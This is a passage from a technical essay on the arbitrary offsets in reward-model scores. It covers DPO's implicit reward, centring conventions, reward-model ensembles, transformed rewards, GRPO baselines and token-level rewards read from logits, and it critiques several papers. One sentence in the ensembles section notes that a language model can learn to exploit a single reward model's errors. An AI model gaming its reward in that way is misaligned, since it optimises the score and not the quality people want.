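The last term depends only on the prompt, so subtracting it keeps the reward in the same equivalence class. Every class therefore contains a reward of the form β log(π/π_ref), where π is the ideal policy for that class. In the example, log Z(x) is 1.30 when the scores are 2 and 1, and 9.30 when they are 10 and 9. Subtracting it gives rewards of 0.70 and −0.30 in both cases.

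The term β log Z(x) is the soft value of the prompt, with each answer weighted by its probability under the reference model. DPO's reward is the only one in the class for which this soft value is zero for every prompt. It closely resembles the log-probability reward for an agent in the two rooms, except that the log-probability is taken relative to π_ref.

Z(x) takes a lot of computation to estimate because it is a sum over all possible answers. DPO doesn't need to compute it, because Z(x) cancels when one answer's score is subtracted from the other's. The method replaces the score in the Bradley-Terry rule with β log(π/π_ref) and adjusts the language model itself until the rule fits the human choices. The condition on the soft value holds automatically because a language model's probabilities already sum to 1. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the closed-form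 policy as the key idea behind DPO.

The convention is convenient, but its rewards are a poor measure of how good the answers to a prompt are overall. If all the answers are equally good, or all equally bad, the ideal policy is the reference model and every answer gets a reward of 0. The average reward under the trained policy is β times the KL divergence from the reference model, so it is highest for the prompts on which training changed the model most. Sorting prompts by this average would find those where the answers vary in quality rather than those where the model answers well.

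### Other ways to set the zero

The next table applies four conventions to the first prompt, with the same reference model and β = 1. The second prompt would give the same numbers if the reference model's probabilities were the same.

| Convention | Better answer | Worse answer | An answer scores 0 if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft value of the prompt is 0 | 0.70 | −0.30 | training leaves its probability unchanged |
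| The worse answer is the reference answer | 1 | 0 | judges like it as much as the reference answer |
| Mean over the reference model's answers is 0 | 0.80 | −0.20 | it matches the reference model's average score |
| The compared pair sums to 0 | 0.50 | −0.50 | it is midway between the compared answers |

Subtracting the score of a reference answer works like choosing an anchor action. Its main advantage is that the result is the log odds that a judge prefers the answer to the reference. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, use variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference for harmlessness. This is sensible for dangerous requests, where a refusal is good enough, but it would be a poor reference for helpfulness, since almost any attempt at a bread recipe is more helpful than a refusal. For helpfulness, they sample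 64 answers to each prompt and use the 85th percentile of the scores as the reference. To avoid sampling for new prompts, they train two networks to predict the mean and spread of the scores and calculate the percentile from those.

*Direct Preference Optimization* mentions that earlier work subtracted the score of one human-written answer. This in effect estimates the soft value from a single sample, so the result depends heavily on who wrote the answer.

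Subtracting each prompt's mean score avoids choosing a reference answer, but the mean depends on which model wrote the answers. Like the sum-to-zero rule, this subtraction also treats the average answer to every prompt as equally good. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists subtracting a running mean among the current fixes for reward models. If that mean covers all prompts together, subtracting it removes a single number from all scores and leaves the differences between the prompts' offsets unchanged.

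Some recent methods fit the scores separately for each task. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), on training agents to write software, compares attempts that had the same outcome on the same task. It fits a Bradley-Terry score to each attempt and re-centres the scores after every fitting step, on the grounds that the later stages use only relative values. That is a good reason to pick any convenient zero, as long as nobody later compares these scores between tasks.

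### Ensembles and the penalty on uncentred scores

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, needed a common zero to combine several reward models. A language model can learn to exploit the errors of a single reward model, and an ensemble may be harder to exploit. A cautious way to combine the scores is to take the lowest one each answer receives, but this minimum is meaningless if each reward model has its own offset.

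Suppose one reward model scores answer A at 2 and answer B at 1, while a second scores A at 11 and B at 13. If we rank the answers by their minimum score across the two models, A wins by 2 to 1, and both minimums come from the first model. Adding 20 to both of the first model's scores makes B win by 13 to 11, with both minimums now coming from the second model. Ranking by the average avoids this problem because adding a constant to all of one model's scores changes the averages for A and B by the same amount.

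Eisenstein and colleagues therefore train each reward model with a small penalty proportional to the square of the sum of the two scores in each pair. (They print the term with a plus sign in an objective to be maximised, but it has to be subtracted to push the sum towards zero.) If each prompt has only one pair, the network can reduce the penalty to zero without changing its predictions, for instance by shifting scores of 10 and 9 to 0.5 and −0.5. With several pairs per prompt, shifting the scores usually can't make every sum zero, so the penalty also slightly distorts the gaps between scores, which is why its weight should be small.

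A shared convention makes the minimum well defined, but the winner can still depend on which convention we choose. If we centre both reward models in the example so that A and B sum to zero, the minimum is −1 for A and −0.5 for B, so B wins. If we instead subtract the score of A, the minimum is 0 for A and −1 for B, so A wins. The underlying comparisons are the same in both cases. The median in larger ensembles and the mean minus the standard deviation across the ensemble have the same weakness, because both depend on the relative offsets of the models. Only the plain mean gives the same winner under every convention.

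Offsets don't explain all the disagreement between reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and network size, from five pretraining runs. On summarisation and helpful dialogue, two reward models from different pretraining runs gave the highest score to different answers from the same set of 16 more than half the time. An offset adds the same amount to all 16 scores and can't change which answer comes first, so these models must differ in how they score the answers relative to one another.

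Reward models trained on labels for single answers, such as whether a summary is factual, have no free offset. Their scores can be read as the log odds of the label, and Eisenstein and colleagues combine them without adjustment.

### Transformed and combined rewards

Adding the scores of two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, is harmless as far as offsets are concerned, because f₁(x) + f₂(x) is just another offset. But a plain sum allows a very helpful answer to make up for being harmful. Wang and colleagues instead pass each score through a curve that flattens at the top:

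u(x,y) = log σ( r(x,y) − r_ref(x) ),

where r_ref(x) is the score of the reference answer. They derive the curve from a definition of the goal. An answer counts as good if a judge would prefer it to the reference answer, which has probability σ(r − r_ref) under the Bradley-Terry rule. Suppose the trained model should reweight the reference model's answers by the probability that they are good, raised to the power 1/β. Comparing this with the formula for the ideal policy shows that the reward has to be the log of that probability.

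If the two judgements are independent for a given prompt and answer, adding the two transformed rewards gives the log-probability that the answer is good in both respects, because the log of a product is the sum of the logs. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the first answer has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each property, and the second has chances of 45% and 99%. The raw scores have the same sum for both answers, but the sum of the transformed rewards implies that the first is 1.8 times as likely to be good in both respects.

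The transformation also limits the pressure to improve answers that are already good. If one answer beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9%, training on raw scores with β = 1 multiplies the odds of the second relative to the first by 10. With the transformed reward, the factor is 1.01. A learned reward model probably cannot tell such answers apart, so the smaller factor seems much more reasonable.

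All of this depends on centring the scores first. Without centring, at β = 1, the transformed reward multiplies the odds of the better answer by 1.20 if the scores are 2 and 1, by 2.72 if they are −9 and −10, and by only 1.0001 if they are 10 and 9, in which case the model learns almost nothing from the prompt. The human comparisons fit all three pairs of scores equally well, so an arbitrary offset determines how much the model learns from each prompt.

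Wang and colleagues tested centring and the curve separately, on helpfulness. Centring alone made no difference, as the theory predicts. The curve without centring did worse than the raw scores. Two automatic judges rated the combination above the raw scores at every distance from the starting model. The reward models had only 220 million parameters and no people judged the results, so the size of the benefit for current models is uncertain. The curve should still fail without centring in current models, because that failure follows from the algebra.

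The reference also acts as a weight when the rewards are combined. If the reference for helpfulness is low, most answers are already on the flat part of the curve, so training concentrates on harmlessness. Wang and colleagues used the median of sampled scores as the reference for both properties when selecting among sampled answers. For reinforcement learning, they raised the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile because a weighted sum of raw scores had worked best there with extra weight on helpfulness. They therefore chose the reference partly for its effect on the result, and they say that better settings may exist.

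### Thresholds and selection across prompts

Best-of-n sampling generates n answers to one prompt and returns the one with the highest score, so the offset doesn't affect which answer it returns. The offset also has no effect on the difference in average score between two language models that answer the same prompts. But the offsets don't cancel in the difference between one model's average score on medical prompts and its average on legal prompts.

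The offset also matters whenever a system applies one threshold to many prompts. A rule that shows only answers scoring above 5 would show both answers to the second prompt and neither answer to the first. Similarly, if developers filter training data by keeping the top-scoring half of the four answers, they keep both answers to the second prompt, which score 10 and 9, and discard even the better answer to the first. Keeping the better answer to *each* prompt avoids this problem, but it keeps an answer even when both are bad.

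*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that a single Bradley-Terry score isn't the probability that an answer is correct. For decisions such as passing a question to a stronger model or blocking an unsafe answer, it recommends a further calibration step that converts scores to probabilities. This helps on average, but one curve for all prompts can't remove offsets that differ between prompts. If a score of 8 sometimes comes from a good answer and sometimes from a high offset, the curve can at best give a probability between the correct values for the two cases.

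*Poolwise* (2026) evaluates reward models for selection across prompts. In one measure, it scores a generic reply to each prompt and correlates that score, across prompts, with the average score of the real answers. A high correlation suggests that much of a score comes from the prompt. It also audits centring on a reference, using 378 prompts, and finds that centring never changes the order of answers to the same prompt. This must be true, because centring subtracts the same number from every answer to a prompt. A benchmark that only ranks answers to the same prompt therefore can't detect bad offsets or show that centring has fixed them.

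### Comparing answers to different prompts

A more direct remedy is to ask judges to compare answers to *different* prompts. Each comparison is evidence about the difference between two offsets. If the better answer to the first prompt scores 2 and the better answer to the second scores 10, the predicted chance that a judge prefers the second is over 99.9%. If judges are evenly split, the offset of the second prompt is 8 too high relative to the first. Once a chain of comparisons connects all the prompts, only one constant is left undetermined for the whole data set, as in the chatbot league. For 40,000 prompts, this takes at least 39,999 comparisons, and more in practice because judges' choices are noisy.

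Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, recommend comparing answers to different prompts for another reason. Two answers by one language model to the same prompt are often of similar quality, and judges make more mistakes when the gap is small. Sun and colleagues calculate how often a judge would label same-prompt pairs correctly if the scores follow a normal distribution. With variance measured in units of the judge's noise, the judge labels 67.5% of pairs correctly at a variance of 1, 72.5% at 2, 77.8% at 4 and 84.3% at 10. Pairs from different prompts also differ because the prompts' average scores differ. If the averages vary as much between prompts as the answers do within them, a variance of 1 becomes 2, and the share of correct labels rises from 67.5% to 72.5%.

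Sun and colleagues ran experiments with six language models (three open models and a fine-tuned version of each) and two main data sets, on helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained each reward model on 40,000 comparisons and used it to pick the best of 500 answers to each test prompt. Over five random seeds, reward models trained on cross-prompt pairs picked better answers than those trained on same-prompt pairs. They plot these gains but do not state their size in the text.

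Cross-prompt pairs helped more when the same-prompt answers were more alike. When the researchers paired the two middle-ranked answers out of ten, same-prompt training often failed to produce a useful reward model, and cross-prompt pairs helped a lot. When they paired the best answer with the worst, the advantage shrank, though cross-prompt pairs did no evident harm. Answers in randomly chosen pairs differed about as little as those in the middle-ranked pairs, which suggests that ordinary data sets have this problem. *Reviving The Classics* (2025), a paper on choosing which answers to label, tested three open models and also finds that cross-prompt comparisons make learning more efficient in most cases.

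The best-of-500 test only ranks answers to the same prompt, so it can't measure whether the offsets improved. The gain must have come from better estimates of differences that same-prompt pairs could already identify in principle. The network shares its weights across prompts, so what it learns from a clear contrast between two prompts can help it rank answers to a single prompt.

Another limitation is that the judge was an existing reward model with added noise. If that model learned from same-prompt pairs, its offsets were arbitrary, and the new reward model would copy them. Human judgments might be more meaningful, but it isn't obvious what people would be judging. Someone who prefers a good explanation of a tax form to a good poem may care more about taxes than about poems. The offset would then reflect the prompt's importance, which may not be what a developer wants from a quality filter.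 The developer could instead ask judges which answer better meets the needs of its own prompt. The comparisons would then identify offsets on that standard, if judges can apply it consistently.

Sun and colleagues also prove that, with enough comparisons, a neural network can recover the reward up to an additive constant. The guarantee covers reward differences only for the kinds of pairs in the training data. If those pairs always share a prompt, the safest reading is that each prompt has its own unknown constant. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, describes the ambiguity this way.

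### Baselines in policy-gradient training

Reinforcement learning algorithms also subtract a number for each prompt, called a baseline, but for a different purpose. A policy-gradient method samples an answer and changes the model's weights in the direction that makes the answer more likely, in proportion to its reward. With a baseline b(x), the estimated gradient is

( r(x,y) − b(x) ) ∇ log π(y|x).

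The baseline b(x) changes the noise in this estimate but not its average. The average of ∇ log π(y|x) over the model's answers is Σ π(y|x) ∇ log π(y|x) = ∇ Σ π(y|x) = ∇ 1 = 0, so the term containing b(x) averages to zero.

If the model currently writes each answer to the second prompt half the time, the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the log odds of the better answer is 0.5 for the better answer and −0.5 for the worse one. Without a baseline, the estimate is 10 × 0.5 = 5 if the model writes the better answer and 9 × (−0.5) = −4.5 if it writes the worse one. The average is 0.25, but a single sample could change the model a lot in either direction. With a baseline of 9.5, the estimate is 0.25 whichever answer the model writes. For the first prompt, the estimates without a baseline are 1 and −0.5, which also average 0.25.

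So the offset doesn't affect the expected gradient, but a large one can make training unstable if nothing removes it. *Direct Preference Optimization* notes that leaving out the soft value doesn't change the optimum but can give the gradient a high variance. PPO, the usual algorithm, learns a value function as its baseline, and this function absorbs the offset. That is probably another reason centring alone made no difference in Wang and colleagues' test.

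A baseline is part of the estimator and would be useful even if every reward had a known and meaningful level. It carries no information about how good the answers to a prompt are. A centring convention instead defines the reward that the developer reports, filters by or transforms. The two are easy to confuse because they can use the same number, such as the mean score for a prompt.

Group methods compute the baseline from several answers to the same prompt. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) subtracts the group's mean score from each answer's score. Scores of 2, 1, 1 and 0 become 1, 0, 0 and −1, and so do scores of 10, 9, 9 and 8, so the offset disappears. Because the mean includes the answer's own score, the expected gradient keeps its direction but shrinks slightly, to 15/16 of its size for a group of 16. Leave-one-out methods avoid this shrinkage by using the mean of the other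 answers' scores.

GRPO usually also divides by the group's standard deviation. Unlike subtracting a baseline, this changes the relative weight of different prompts, so it can change what a network with limited capacity learns. The offset still cancels, because adding a constant to every score leaves the standard deviation unchanged.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) covers GRPO and the leave-one-out method among the main policy-gradient algorithms for language models. It describes three main methods used after pretraining: imitation of example answers, preference training, and reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can verify. When a verifier gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, zero means the answer is wrong, but subtracting the group mean removes that meaning. Every answer then gets an advantage of zero if the model always solves the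 problem, and also if it never does.

The distinction between offsets and differences also matters when testing a reward model for bias. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) swaps the demographic wording of prompts and uses Skywork-Reward-V2, a current open reward model, to score the same answer under both versions. The scores are systematically higher when the prompt describes a white or male person. This gap alone could be a difference in offsets between the prompts, which GRPO would subtract.

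But the gap depends on which version the answer was written for. Answers written for the "white" version score 0.331 higher under that version than under the "black" one. Answers written for the "black" version also score higher under the "white" one, but only by 0.153. Subtracting one gap from the other cancels the offsets of the two prompts and leaves 0.178. The reward model therefore favours answers tailored to the demographic wording of the prompt, and GRPO would train a language model to write them.

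## Rewards for single tokens read from a language model

Reward models score a whole answer, so their scores don't show which part of a long answer went wrong. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so we can treat each token as an action. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and each action adds one token to it. The network outputs a raw score, called a logit, for each possible next token, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Softmax also turns Q-values into choice probabilities, so several papers treat the logits as Q-values and calculate a reward for every token from them.

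### From logits to rewards

Adding a token to a text always gives the same new text, so chance plays no part in the transitions. Most of these papers also don't discount, so γ = 1. Rearranging the definition of the Q-value then gives

r(context, token) = Q(context, token) − V(next context).

To use this formula, an analyst runs the network over a finished answer, takes the logit of each token in the answer, and subtracts V, the log of the summed exponentials of the logits at the next position. For the last token, V is zero because nothing follows it.

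The earlier proofs needed γ below 1, but because answers end, we can work backwards from the last token instead. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) proves that, under mild assumptions, reward functions for text and Q-functions match one to one. It concludes that every language model is the optimal softmax agent for some reward function. The result takes the Q-values as given, but data on which tokens people write determine only the token probabilities.

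### One free number in each context

Suppose we add a number k to all the logits in a context, and let k differ between contexts. The probabilities stay the same and the soft value of each context rises by its k. Each token's reward becomes

r'(context, token) = r(context, token) + k(context) − k(next context).

This is the usual shift with γ = 1, so it changes the total reward for an answer only by k at the start minus k at the end. The value after the last token is fixed at zero, so k is zero there and the total changes only by k for the prompt.

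Take an answer of two tokens with log-probabilities of −0.5 and −1.0 (probabilities of 61% and 37%). The table changes k only in the middle context, after the first token:

| k in the middle context | Reward for first token | Reward for second token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | −1.0 | −1.5 |
| 3 | −3.5 | 2.0 | −1.5 |
| −0.5 | 0 | −1.5 | −1.5 |

In the top row, the soft value is zero in every context, so the rewards are the log-probabilities. With k = 3, the first token looks like a bad mistake and the second like an excellent recovery. With k = −0.5, the last token gets the whole reward. We therefore can't determine from the probabilities whether an answer earns its reward gradually or all at the end.

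Comparing two candidate tokens in the *same* context doesn't help, because they lead to different contexts. Suppose the only alternative to the first token has a probability of 39% and leads to a context where k = 0, so its reward is −0.93. If the first token, which is likelier, leads to a context where k = 3, its reward is −3.5, and the less likely token has the higher reward.

In the two rooms, we could compare routes that started and ended in the same place. Two different strings of tokens never lead to the same unfinished context, because the context records every token. Only finished answers share an end state, so the probabilities determine only the total reward of each finished answer, up to a constant for each prompt.

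A developer can run into this by accident, because many programming interfaces return log-probabilities instead of raw logits. Treating the log-probabilities as Q-values gives the rewards in the top row, while the same model's raw logits usually give different rewards.

### Token rewards in a model trained on preferences

Rafailov and colleagues mention the free number k, noting that adding the same amount to every logit changes the rewards but not the policy. For models trained with DPO, they avoid the problem by using β log(π/π_ref) as the reward for each token, which is the token-level version of DPO's reward for whole answers. This reward depends only on probabilities, so k does not affect it.

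Rafailov and colleagues illustrate token rewards with two summaries of a Reddit post about a job interview. One is correct, while the other wrongly gives the salary offer as 250k and calls the job a management position. Both errors stand out in the token rewards, although the model had learned only from comparisons of whole summaries. The example is encouraging, but the evidence is qualitative, and they call for a larger study. The token rewards are also advantages, meaning they estimate how much each token changes the answer's prospects. Someone looking for errors probably wants that estimate, but it doesn't show how much reward arrives at the token.

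A second experiment used beam search, which extends several partial answers at once and keeps the most probable ones. On 256 test prompts, keeping five partial summaries raised the win rate by 10–15% over ordinary decoding, with GPT-4 as the judge. Wider searches produced much longer summaries and lower win rates.

Rafailov and colleagues interpret this as a search for high reward. Their argument holds for every k because it adds the value of the unfinished text to the rewards so far. In the two-token example, the reward for the first token plus the value of the middle context is −0.5 in both rows (−0.5 + 0 in the top row and −3.5 + 3 in the second). A search that added up only the token rewards would rank partial answers differently for different k.

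### The claim that every language model contains a reward model

In *Generalist Reward Models*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that ordinary next-token training already produces a general-purpose reward model, which an analyst can extract without further training. They call this the *endogenous reward*.

Their argument starts from an inverse reinforcement learning method that chooses Q-values to maximize the average of Q(context, token) − V(context) over recorded text. This difference is the token's log-probability, so the method has the same objective as next-token training, and a trained model's logits are one solution. Adding a constant to every logit in a context raises Q and V equally, so the shifted logits are also a solution, and a different constant can be added in each context. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, a 2026 survey,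 overstates the result by calling it a proof that the logits represent the optimal Q-function.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could recover the true reward even with perfect knowledge of the expert's policy. Their first theorem therefore covers only preferences between two answers to the same prompt, where the offsets cancel. It bounds the error in the predicted chance of preferring one answer by αHε/2, where α is the temperature, H is the number of tokens and ε is the largest error in any log-probability. For an answer of 500 tokens with α = 1 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 2.5. An error in a probability can't exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative for long answers unless the model matches the expert extremely closely.

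They also report that the endogenous reward beats prompting a language model to act as a judge, and that it can beat reward models trained on human labels. If the test compares finished answers to one prompt, these results don't show whether the token rewards are right. An answer's total reward is its log-probability plus a constant for the prompt, so the test would only measure how well log-probability works as a score.

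The same applies to training on the total. With an entropy bonus of weight α, the model is already optimal for this reward, so training would change nothing. Without the bonus, training pushes the model towards its most probable answers, whatever the offsets are. Li and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning on their reward makes the worst-case error grow linearly with answer length instead of quadratically. That may be a real benefit, but it doesn't require a particular k.

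The offset does matter in one of their examples. Some systems score an answer by asking a language model whether it is correct and taking the probability of "Yes". Li and colleagues present this as a special case of their reward, with "Yes" as a one-token answer, but they get this match only by leaving V out. V doesn't cancel here because the prompt includes the answer under review, so two candidate answers give two different starting contexts. Suppose "Yes" has a probability of 90% for one candidate and 60% for the other. If V is 10 in the first context and 11 in the second, the full formula gives 9.89 and 10.49, which reverses the ranking.

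### A reward from which the offset cancels

*LC-ERD* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) criticises the endogenous reward for measuring how likely a step is instead of whether it is logically sound. The method samples 64 solutions to each problem, keeps those with a correct final answer, and combines the logits along them into a "consensus" policy. It then adds a shaping term to the endogenous reward, whose potential is V minus β times the KL divergence between the current policy and the consensus.

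The V in the potential cancels the V in the endogenous reward exactly, which leaves

α log π(token|context) + β[KL(context) − γKL(next context)].

This final reward depends only on probabilities, so k has no effect on it. But another part of the training objective penalises the squared difference between the model's raw logits and the consensus logits. If two networks gave the same probabilities but their logits differed by 3 throughout, the squared difference would still be 9 on every token.

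Chen and colleagues claim in an appendix that the softmax normalisation removes the ambiguity and makes the reward unique. This is wrong, because the probabilities sum to 1 for every k. Their own formula for the gradient shows why training doesn't fix k. The gradient for each logit is proportional to the model's probability for that token minus its frequency in the data. Both sets of numbers sum to 1, so the gradients in a context sum to zero and put no direct pressure on the overall level of the logits. (The level can still drift, because the same weights produce the logits in every context.)

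With a 72-billion-parameter model, LC-ERD solved 65.2% of problems on the MATH benchmark. The untrained base model solved 46.2%, and a baseline using the endogenous reward solved 53.9%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because LC-ERD also filters its samples by whether the final answer is correct. Removing the shaping potential lowered the score to 58.4%, so the potential seems to help training. The experiments don't test whether matching raw logits works better than matching probabilities, which is the comparison relevant to k.

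### Information in the actual logits

The best reply to this is that a trained network has definite logits. Many values of k would fit the data, but the network computes one of them from the text, and that value might reflect something its probabilities leave out. For instance, all the logits might be higher in contexts that resemble the training data, which is consistent with the algebra.

There are two reasons to doubt this, though. Some developers add a small penalty that pushes V towards zero, so the offsets depend partly on how the model was trained. The offset in the final logits also can't influence what the model writes, because only the chosen token goes back into the network, and its probability is the same for every k.

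He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving Action Bottleneck*, provide the most direct evidence that the offset is useful. They study models that reason in text and then act in an environment, such as a puzzle or an online shop. They define the *energy* of a token position as minus the log of the summed exponentials of the logits, so it equals −V and falls by k when all the logits rise by k. Tan and Hong (2025), in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*, apply the term *energy* to whole answers, where reward is negative energy and each prompt has its own normalising constant.

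He and colleagues interpret high energy as uncertainty, but this doesn't follow from the formula. If two tokens both have logits of 0, the model is completely uncertain between them and the energy is −0.69. If the logits are 0 and −10, the model is almost certain and the energy is about 0, which is higher. Adding 5 to both logits in the second case lowers its energy to about −5, which is below the energy in the first case. So if energy tracks uncertainty in real networks, the offsets must be part of the reason.

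This was tested on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, with a 3-billion-parameter model. The model attempted each puzzle several times, and its rewards varied between attempts. A frozen copy of the model supplied the energy of each token. Averaged over the tokens that stated moves, about 4% of the text, the energy had a correlation of 0.54 with the variation in reward. The energy of the reasoning tokens had essentially no correlation with it.

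The correlation doesn't show that V measures value. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, its variance is the same for a puzzle the model solves 10% of the time as for one it solves 90% of the time, although the expected rewards differ. Nor does the correlation show that the offset causes it, because a measure based only on probabilities might correlate just as well.

A later experiment comes closer to separating the two. He and colleagues trained agents for a simulated shop, giving less weight to reasoning tokens and more to action tokens with high energy. They then replaced energy with other signals and kept everything else the same:

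| Signal for weighting action tokens | Purchases that match the request | Changes with k |
|---|---|---|
| Energy of the frozen model | 36.7% | Yes |
| Entropy of the frozen model | 30.9% | No |
| Change in log-probability since the frozen model | 29.4% | No |
| Minus the log-probability under the current model | 26.2% | No |

Energy and entropy come from the same logits, and He and colleagues suggest that energy does better because it keeps the scale of the logits. That is possible, but the evidence is weak. In a test of 256 prompts with one attempt each, energy gave 94 successes and entropy gave 79. If we treat the attempts as independent, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 16% of the time, before counting any variation between training runs. The result also depended on how strongly energy affected the weights. Success was 29.7% without energy, 39.8% at twice the usual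 strength and 25.4% at four times.

### Value signals in activations

A network's internal activations are a more promising place to look than its final logits. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, trained a small network, called a probe, to predict from one layer's activations whether the model would answer correctly. They then removed the probe's least important inputs and tested it on new problems, before the model had written any of its answer. The probe was about as accurate with less than 1% of the layer's neurons as with all of them. Xu and colleagues call the remaining neurons *value neurons* and report finding them in several models and on maths, science, coding and instruction-following tasks.

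The probe's predictions were only moderately accurate at the start. By the end of the answer, it ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one more than 80% of the time in most cases.

To test whether the model uses these neurons, Xu and colleagues set the top 1% in a single layer to zero and measured accuracy on 500 maths problems. They did this for four layers of a 7-billion-parameter model that normally solved 75.2%. Average accuracy fell to 20.3%, compared with 74.6% when they zeroed the same number of random neurons. In one layer, zeroing the value neurons cut accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks by 16 to 40 percentage points but changed accuracy on two factual recall tests by less than 4 points.

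The neurons clearly matter for reasoning, but they could do so without representing value. Xu and colleagues call these tests preliminary and warn that the selected neurons may overlap with those that have unusually large activations, which the comparison with random neurons doesn't rule out. In one layer, removing neurons selected by an existing pruning method also lowered accuracy, from 75.2% to 48.2%.

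The study supports part of the reply. Before a solution begins, the model's activations contain some information about whether it will be correct, while the probabilities of its first token are unlikely to reveal much. But the value the probe reads from the activations is the model's chance of success, not the log of the summed exponentials of its logits. The probe also learned its scale from records of which answers were correct, with 0 for failure and 1 for success. Those records provide the evidence about level that the probabilities lack, much as measured outcomes did for the baseline conventions. The study therefore does not support subtracting the next context's V from a logit and calling the result a reward.

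Xu and colleagues motivate their search with the formula log π = (Q − V)/τ, and suggest that a capable policy may therefore encode value. But the formula holds for any V, so evidence that a policy encodes value has to come from their experiments.

### Testing whether an offset means something

An analyst could measure the value of an unfinished answer by sampling many completions and counting how many are correct. Xu and colleagues do this at the end of each paragraph to estimate how much the paragraph changed the chance of success. If the offsets carry information about value, V computed from the logits should help predict these success rates on new prompts, even after the analyst controls for entropy and everything else in the next-token probabilities.

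Another test would compare two networks trained on the same text from different random starting weights. If the offsets reflect the text, V should rise and fall together in both networks across contexts. If the offsets are accidents of training, V should vary differently in each network, even where the probabilities match. Agreement would be weaker evidence than disagreement, because using the same training method could give both networks the same meaningless pattern.

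The analyst should test the token rewards themselves on a task where the split between tokens matters, such as finding the first wrong step in solutions that people have marked. Rewards that use the network's own offsets would have to do better on this task than both plain log-probabilities and rewards whose offsets come from randomly chosen other contexts.

Passing these tests would make the offset a useful signal, but interpreting r as an expert's reward also requires V to have the right scale. When expected future reward rises by 1, in units of the temperature, V must also rise by 1. If V rose by 2 instead, the formula would deduct twice the right amount from every token that raised expected future reward.
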